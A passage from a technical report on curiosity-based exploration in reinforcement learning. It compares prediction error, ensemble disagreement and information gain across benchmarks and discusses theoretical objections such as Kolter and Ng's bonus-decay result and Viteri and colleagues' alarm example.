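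This is weak evidence against curiosity signals, because the benchmark discards much of what they are supposed to improve. It keeps the policy, the value network and the image encoder, but it deletes the agent's stored experience and doesn't use a world model to learn the new task. An agent could have learned an excellent model and still score badly because its last exploratory policy was a poor starting point for learning to walk. Plan2Explore kept its data and world model when it received a task.

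Later papers have kept the protocol. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) used it for 1,920 runs, covering ten algorithms with and without a proposed addition. *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) notes that CIC, a newer method, does best on the benchmark when its reward is only the distance to the nearest neighbours, another estimate of state entropy. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still takes its curiosity baselines from the benchmark's official code. Reusing code makes results easier to compare, but it also carries over any weakness in the original implementations.

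### How implementation changes the ranking

*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) reimplemented eight intrinsic rewards and compared their results with earlier ones. One test used DoorKey, a grid world where the agent needs a key to get through a locked door, and another used a set of 200 mazes. One of the rewards, RIDE, favours actions that greatly change the features the agent uses to represent the state.

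| Environment and score | Reward | Earlier result | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 × 16, success rate | RIDE | 25% | 12% |
| | Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0% | 60% |
| | Random network distillation | 0% | 60% |
| 200 mazes, average reward | E3B | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| | Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| | Random network distillation | 1.7 | 5.0 |

In both environments, the reward that ranked first in the earlier results ranked last in the new ones. Results from the new implementations also differ from each other. Yuan and colleagues found the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation about equal on DoorKey, but *ARM-FM* (2025), which adapted code from the same library, found that the Intrinsic Curiosity Module consistently did better than both random network distillation and disagreement on DoorKey tasks.

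To find out which details matter, Yuan and colleagues kept the policy learner's settings fixed and varied one part of the reward's implementation at a time, with ten seeds. In Super Mario Bros. without the game score, random network distillation earned nothing unless the researchers normalised the observations with a running mean and standard deviation. Almost all the rewards failed without some normalisation of the reward itself. For random network distillation, one method of choosing a network's initial weights was better in Super Mario Bros. but worse in DoorKey.

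The three sources show why the scale of a reward has such a strong effect. Suppose an agent picks each source with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected reward, a common way of turning values into choices:

| Reward | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.02% | 73% | 27% |
| Information gain | 41% | 30% | 29% |

Information gain ranks the sources correctly, but the differences are so small that the agent acts almost at random. In the maze test by Hou and colleagues, every reward had a weight of 1 and every agent had the same incentive to vary its actions. Equal weights favour rewards that happen to have larger values.

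Normalisation reduces this problem, but it can also keep the reward from fading as the agent learns, as VIME's division by a median can. Joseph and colleagues subtract a running mean from each reward and divide by a running standard deviation. This does little harm in their tests because the agents have no task to neglect. Radji and Maillard also normalise their bonuses, and argue that the weight on the bonus therefore doesn't affect the comparison between methods. That is true only if the same weight suits every method, which they can't establish by testing a single shared value.

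Standardizing features and policy learning causes similar difficulties. In the driving study *InDRiVE*, disagreement, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation all use the same latent features, stored experience and training schedule. Only the reward differs, but the Intrinsic Curiosity Module was designed to learn its own features. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of exploration in fruit flies, reports such changes explicitly. Its Intrinsic Curiosity Module starts from the policy's features instead of raw pixels. Its random network distillation uses one value estimate for all rewards, while the original kept separate estimates for curiosity and the task. Yuan and colleagues found that separate estimates worked better in their mazes, so a change made for uniformity can put a method at a disadvantage.

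### Artificial noise and equal steps

Most of the noise in these tests comes from an action the agent doesn't need, such as standing still or dropping an object, so the agent can avoid it by learning not to take that action. Noise is harder to avoid when it comes from something useful, such as the robot's ordinary controls in AntMaze or the centre button in Puzzle. The results for these two tasks differ from those in the grid worlds and from each other. In Puzzle, random network distillation kept most of its coverage, and the product of E3B and Plan2Explore did better with noise than without it, which Joseph and colleagues can't explain. The success of ensembles in the grid worlds is therefore limited evidence of how well they handle noise that is part of the task.

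The comparisons also mostly give each method the same number of environment steps rather than the same amount of computation. If simulator steps are quick, this favours the ensemble in the tests by Hou and colleagues, because an agent with a simpler reward could have used the saved computation to collect more experience. On a real robot, equal steps are the fairer basis for comparison.

### Results that survive these differences

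Prediction error fails when an agent can produce noise at will. It failed with a table of counts, with model-free learning in Mountain Car and with imagined rollouts in DreamerV2, so the problem isn't specific to one learner or set of features. Ensemble disagreement kept working in both noisy comparisons that used neural networks. Learning Progress Monitoring may be even more robust, but the evidence comes from the team that proposed it, and its lead over the ensemble in Mountain Car could be due to chance.

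Without added noise, the ranking of the signals changes from test to test. Prediction error matched disagreement in Mountain Car and led the image-based half of the 2021 benchmark, while state entropy led the other half and did best in ObstructedMaze. These tests therefore give a designer who expects little noise no strong reason to prefer a more elaborate signal.

The direct evidence for information gain comes mainly from small environments where an agent can compute it. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Joseph and colleagues included VIME, weight change or each other's methods in their comparisons. Linke and colleagues tested weight change against many alternatives, but with learners that had a single weight each. No study here tests weight change, prediction gain, disagreement and a variational estimate of information gain together in a large neural network.

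## Is information gain itself the right thing to maximise?

So far, this report has judged signals by how closely they approximate information gain. That standard makes sense only if maximising information gain leads to good exploration. The theory of experimental design gives good reasons to think it does. But an exploration bonus based on information gain can be too small to protect an agent from bad luck, and much of the information may be useless for the agent's task.

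### The case from experimental design

Lindley proposed information gain for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than at a particular decision, and a curious agent without a task has the same aim. David Blackwell's 1953 method for comparing experiments strengthens the case for maximising it. Suppose anyone with the result of experiment E can process it, perhaps by adding random noise, to imitate the result of experiment F perfectly. For example, if sources A and B measured the same quantity, adding noise of variance 8 to a reading from A would imitate a reading from B. Whenever such imitation is possible, E is at least as useful as F for every decision, because anyone with E's result could imitate F's and act on that, and information gain never ranks E below F.

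Some other measures of how far beliefs move do rank them wrongly once an agent adds up its rewards. Viteri and colleagues give an example with sixteen equally likely worlds, each labelled by four bits. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three of them, one per step, and the agent never learns the fourth. The total rewards without discounting are:

| Reward for each change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
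|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits (1 bit = 0.69 nats) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the square root of probability | 1.50 | 1.76 |

An agent that maximised either of the last two rewards would choose to learn less, because several small revisions add up to more reward than one large one. With information gain, the expected total is the same however the evidence is split up. The weight-change reward used by Linke and colleagues also sums absolute changes, though in weights rather than probabilities, so it may have the same flaw.

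Another argument is that information gain fades, so it eventually stops distorting the task. How soon depends on the environment. Caron and colleagues derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)) for a Gaussian process that learns from n observations, where d is the number of state and action dimensions and α measures how smooth the dynamics are. With α = 2, halving this rate takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions and about 33,000 times as much in 26, the number of inputs to VIME's model for HalfCheetah. This rate applies to passively collected data, and an agent that chooses its observations may do better.

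### A bonus that shrinks too fast

When a task has its own rewards, researchers usually add a bonus to make the agent optimistic. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent acting on an optimistic model either collects the reward the model predicted or learns that the model was wrong. The bonus therefore has to keep the agent optimistic until it has enough data.

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proved that some bonuses shrink too fast to do this. The guarantee at stake is known as PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". An algorithm has it if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

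V(current policy) ≥ V(best policy) − ε

at all but a limited number of time steps. V is the expected task reward from the agent's present state. The limit may grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the planning horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. Kolter and Ng showed that an algorithm can't have this guarantee if its bonus after n visits is at most β/nᵖ, for any constant β and any p above ½. Information gain falls as about 1/(2n), so the theorem applies to it whatever weight the agent gives it.

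The proof uses two slot machines. The first pays 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing, but the agent doesn't know this probability. The second always pays a known amount slightly below ¾. The agent picks the machine with the higher sum of estimated payoff and bonus. The second machine has no bonus because there is nothing to learn about it.

| Pulls of the first machine | Standard deviation of its average payoff | Information gain, 1/(2n) | Bonus of 1/√n |
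|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0043 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

After 100 pulls, there is about a 45% chance that the average is further below ¾ than information gain can make up for. With the 1/√n bonus, the chance is about 1%. If the shortfall exceeds the bonus, the agent switches to the second machine and stops collecting data on the first, so it never corrects its estimate and keeps making the wrong choice. Multiplying information gain by 20 makes the two bonuses equal at 100 pulls, but by 10,000 pulls the multiplied bonus is less than a quarter of the average's standard deviation.

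This result concerns task reward, which is all that V includes. An agent that maximised information gain alone would keep pulling the first machine, since pulling the second provides no information, and would learn the payoff probability to any desired precision. The theorem is therefore an objection to using information gain as a bonus for a task, but not to using it for pure exploration.

One remedy is to reward the square root of the information gain. For Gaussian beliefs, a small information gain is about t²/2s², so the square root of twice the gain is about t/s, the agent's uncertainty in units of the noise. After n readings from a flat prior this is 1/√n, which shrinks no faster than the chance error it has to offset. The 1/√N̂ bonus that Bellemare and colleagues used in place of their prediction gain follows the same logic. But these square roots don't add up to the information in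 a whole trajectory, so the agent loses the additivity that gave the right answer in the four-bit example.

Kolter and Ng themselves reply that the guarantee is too strict. Even the optimal Bayesian policy, which plans over its own future beliefs to maximise expected reward over a horizon of H steps, lacks it. That policy may also give up on the better machine if further pulls are unlikely to gain more reward than they lose within the horizon. They prove that with a bonus of 2H²/(1 + n), where n includes the prior's counts, the agent performs within ε of this policy on all but about |S||A|H⁶/ε² steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem covers a bonus computed from counts, so it supports information gain only to the extent that both shrink at a rate of 1/n. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) later proved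 a tighter limit for a method that builds the optimism into the Bayesian update.

Kolter and Ng tuned the weight of each bonus in a small test on a five-state chain, and the 1/n bonus earned more reward than the 1/√n bonus. The best weight for the 1/n bonus was 2.5, far below the 72 that their theorem requires. The possible loss is also modest, since the payoffs of the two machines in the proof differ by 3/(64β) for a bonus of β/n. This difference is 0.09 for information gain with a weight of 1 and 0.005 with a weight of 20.

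### The alarm that may never ring

Viteri and colleagues raise an objection that applies even without a task. In their environment, an alarm will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

- Inspection tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- Play gives no such answer but keeps the display on. It responds to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows.

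The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. It initially assigns probability ½ to no alarm, ¼ to an alarm at the first opportunity, ⅛ to one at the second, and so on.

Their criterion extends Blackwell's comparison from experiments to policies. One policy explores at least as well as another if a decoder can use its history to imitate the history the other would have produced if followed from the start. The decoder is a fixed procedure that may be random but can't depend on which world the agent is in. Its error in a given world is the total variation distance between the distributions of the imitated and real histories, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With enough data, the largest error across all possible worlds must become arbitrarily small.

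Inspection is strictly better by this criterion. A decoder given the history of an agent that inspected can copy the alarm observations and generate the display's responses from the known rule. If the agent played instead, the decoder can do no better than guess the inspection result, because the alarm might still ring later however long it has been silent. If the agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

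Several common signals still reward play more than inspection. With a pseudo-count bonus on what the agent observes, an agent can earn at least 85 over 1,000 steps by playing, but at most 66 by inspecting. Surprisal is one bit for every random colour and zero for a blank display, so an agent that maximises it plays regardless of its discount factor. Empowerment rewards the agent's control over the digits, so an agent that maximises it also plays.

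Information gain pays nothing for the display, because the agent has nothing to learn about it. The expected totals are:

| Alarm observations so far | Information after inspecting (bits) | Information after playing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1.97 | 1.87 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 |

An agent that maximises information gain over any finite horizon, or with any discount factor below 1, will inspect. The failure that Viteri and colleagues prove occurs only when the agent maximises the undiscounted total over an endless lifetime. Every policy then earns 2 bits, so a maximising agent may choose play.

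This is a weak objection to information gain as a practical reward, since most agents discount future rewards or eventually stop. The tie also comes from the difference between average and worst-case error. After the alarm has stayed silent on ten opportunities to ring, the agent that played gives it only a 0.1% chance of ever ringing. Its average error is almost as low as that of the agent that inspected, so the difference between them matters only if an agent must be accurate in every world.

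That difference also explains when the usual rewards succeed. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each a positive probability, the undiscounted totals of information gain and of squared changes in probability both rise whenever exploration strictly improves. The proof relies on the fact that the error in any one world is at most the average error divided by the smallest prior probability. With four equally likely worlds, an average error of 1% means an error of at most 4% in any of them. In the alarm environment, the prior probabilities get arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no such limit.

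The result for information gain also holds for an infinite set of worlds if the prior has finite entropy and gives every world a positive probability, and if the set is compact, which roughly means that it contains its own limits. The set of worlds in the alarm environment isn't compact, because worlds with later and later alarms approach one where inspection indicates an alarm that never comes, and the set doesn't include that world.

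Discounting breaks the tie in the alarm environment but can cause a different mistake. With γ = 0.99, two bits that arrive after 100 steps are worth 0.73 bits at the start, so the agent would choose one immediate bit instead.

Viteri and colleagues construct an alternative score from the imitation errors themselves, which rises with every strict improvement for any set of worlds. They also prove that no algorithm can compute such a score for every computable policy. They tested short-horizon versions on 22 small sets of worlds. In 18 of them, minimising the average imitation error gave a lower worst-case error than rewarding squared changes in probability, and in two it gave a higher one. But they designed the analysis after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark had shown no wins over the same reward. There is little evidence yet that the new score would help in practice.

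### Information that no task needs

A smaller example in the same paper has a world with two unknown bits, where the agent's first action reveals one and makes the other permanently unavailable. Information gain is one bit for either choice, and neither is better by the imitation criterion. Which bit is more useful depends on the task, so it can't be determined by any general measure of exploration.

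The same problem can make an agent waste most of its time. In the building with twenty pairs of doors, finding out which door of a pair leads on yields 0.69 nats, or 13.9 nats for the whole route. Suppose the building also has a side room with 1,000 switches, each equally likely to work or not, and none connected to the reward. Testing them all yields 693 nats. Unlike the noisy TV, the switches provide real knowledge, so an agent maximising a perfect estimate of information gain would still go to the side room.

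Belikov thinks that changing the agent alone probably can't solve this kind of problem, and proposes changing the environment. If every action uses energy, an agent can't stay with one source of information indefinitely because it has to look for food. So far this is a proposal for experiments.

Another reply is to value information by its effect on future reward, as the optimal Bayesian policy does. Suppose the agent will later choose between a safe payoff and a payoff equal to source A's unknown value θ, and its belief about θ is N(0, 1). If the safe payoff is 0, learning θ exactly would raise the agent's expected payoff by 0.40. If the safe payoff is 3, learning θ would raise it by only 0.0004, because θ is very unlikely to exceed 3 and change the agent's choice. The expected information gain from the first reading is 0.347 nats in both cases.

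Kolter and Ng explain that an agent can match the Bayesian policy without learning the true dynamics, because its beliefs only have to be settled enough that further updates can't add much reward. Information-directed sampling applies a similar idea by weighing the reward an action is expected to lose against the information it is expected to provide about which action is best. *MaxInfoRL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) counts it among the theoretically sound strategies for bandit problems.

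Weighting information by its value requires a known task, and doing it exactly requires the planning over beliefs that curiosity signals are meant to avoid. Approximations can discard too much. Barron and colleagues' world model, for example, depends on a value network that, early in training, may not yet represent what matters. When the task is still unknown, the switches may turn out to be useful, and Little and Sommer's results suggest that a generally accurate model is a reasonable aim.

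A simpler approach is to keep the information general and control how much task reward the agent gives up for it. Sukhija and colleagues do this by training a policy π to maximise

Q(s, a) − α₁ log π(a | s) + α₂ I(s, a)

Q is the agent's estimate of future return, and the second term rewards varied actions. I is the information gain estimated from an ensemble, calculated by summing twice the Gaussian formula for the three sources over everything the ensemble predicts. The ensemble predicts the task reward as well as the next state, so the bonus also includes information gain about the reward. This does little to focus the bonus on the task, since for a simulated humanoid with 67 state dimensions, the reward is only one of 68 terms in the sum.

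The method sets α₂ automatically by comparing the policy with a slowly updated copy of itself. α₂ rises when the policy's actions are less informative than the copy's and falls when they are more informative. The designer doesn't have to choose a target in nats, which would depend on the model and the task.

Sukhija and colleagues also describe a version that takes the most informative course of action with a small probability and otherwise maximises task reward. This avoids the problem with the slot machines, because the agent's exploratory choices depend only on how the information gains rank, so it would keep returning to the first machine however small the gain became. Sukhija and colleagues prove that the average reward lost per pull tends to zero in slot-machine problems, but they have no such guarantee for environments with many states.

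The main method was tested with soft actor-critic, a standard model-free learner, using five seeds per task. It was best or among the best on every task in the main comparison of simulated control problems. A harder test penalised large actions on Pendulum, CartPole and Walker, which can lead an agent to stay still. Plain soft actor-critic struggled, especially on CartPole and Walker, while the new method did best. An earlier rule for tuning the curiosity weight had quickly reduced it to zero. The method also beat plain soft actor-critic on a set of humanoid robot tasks, apart from a slight delay in learning to stand.

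These results are better evidence for balancing curiosity against the task than for information gain itself. One of the rival agents used ensemble disagreement, which is nearly the same signal, but it spent the first quarter of training on exploration alone and used no curiosity signal afterwards. That schedule probably explains its lower scores. Control tasks like these also contain few things the agent could learn about that are irrelevant to the reward, so they hardly test whether it would ignore the 1,000 switches.
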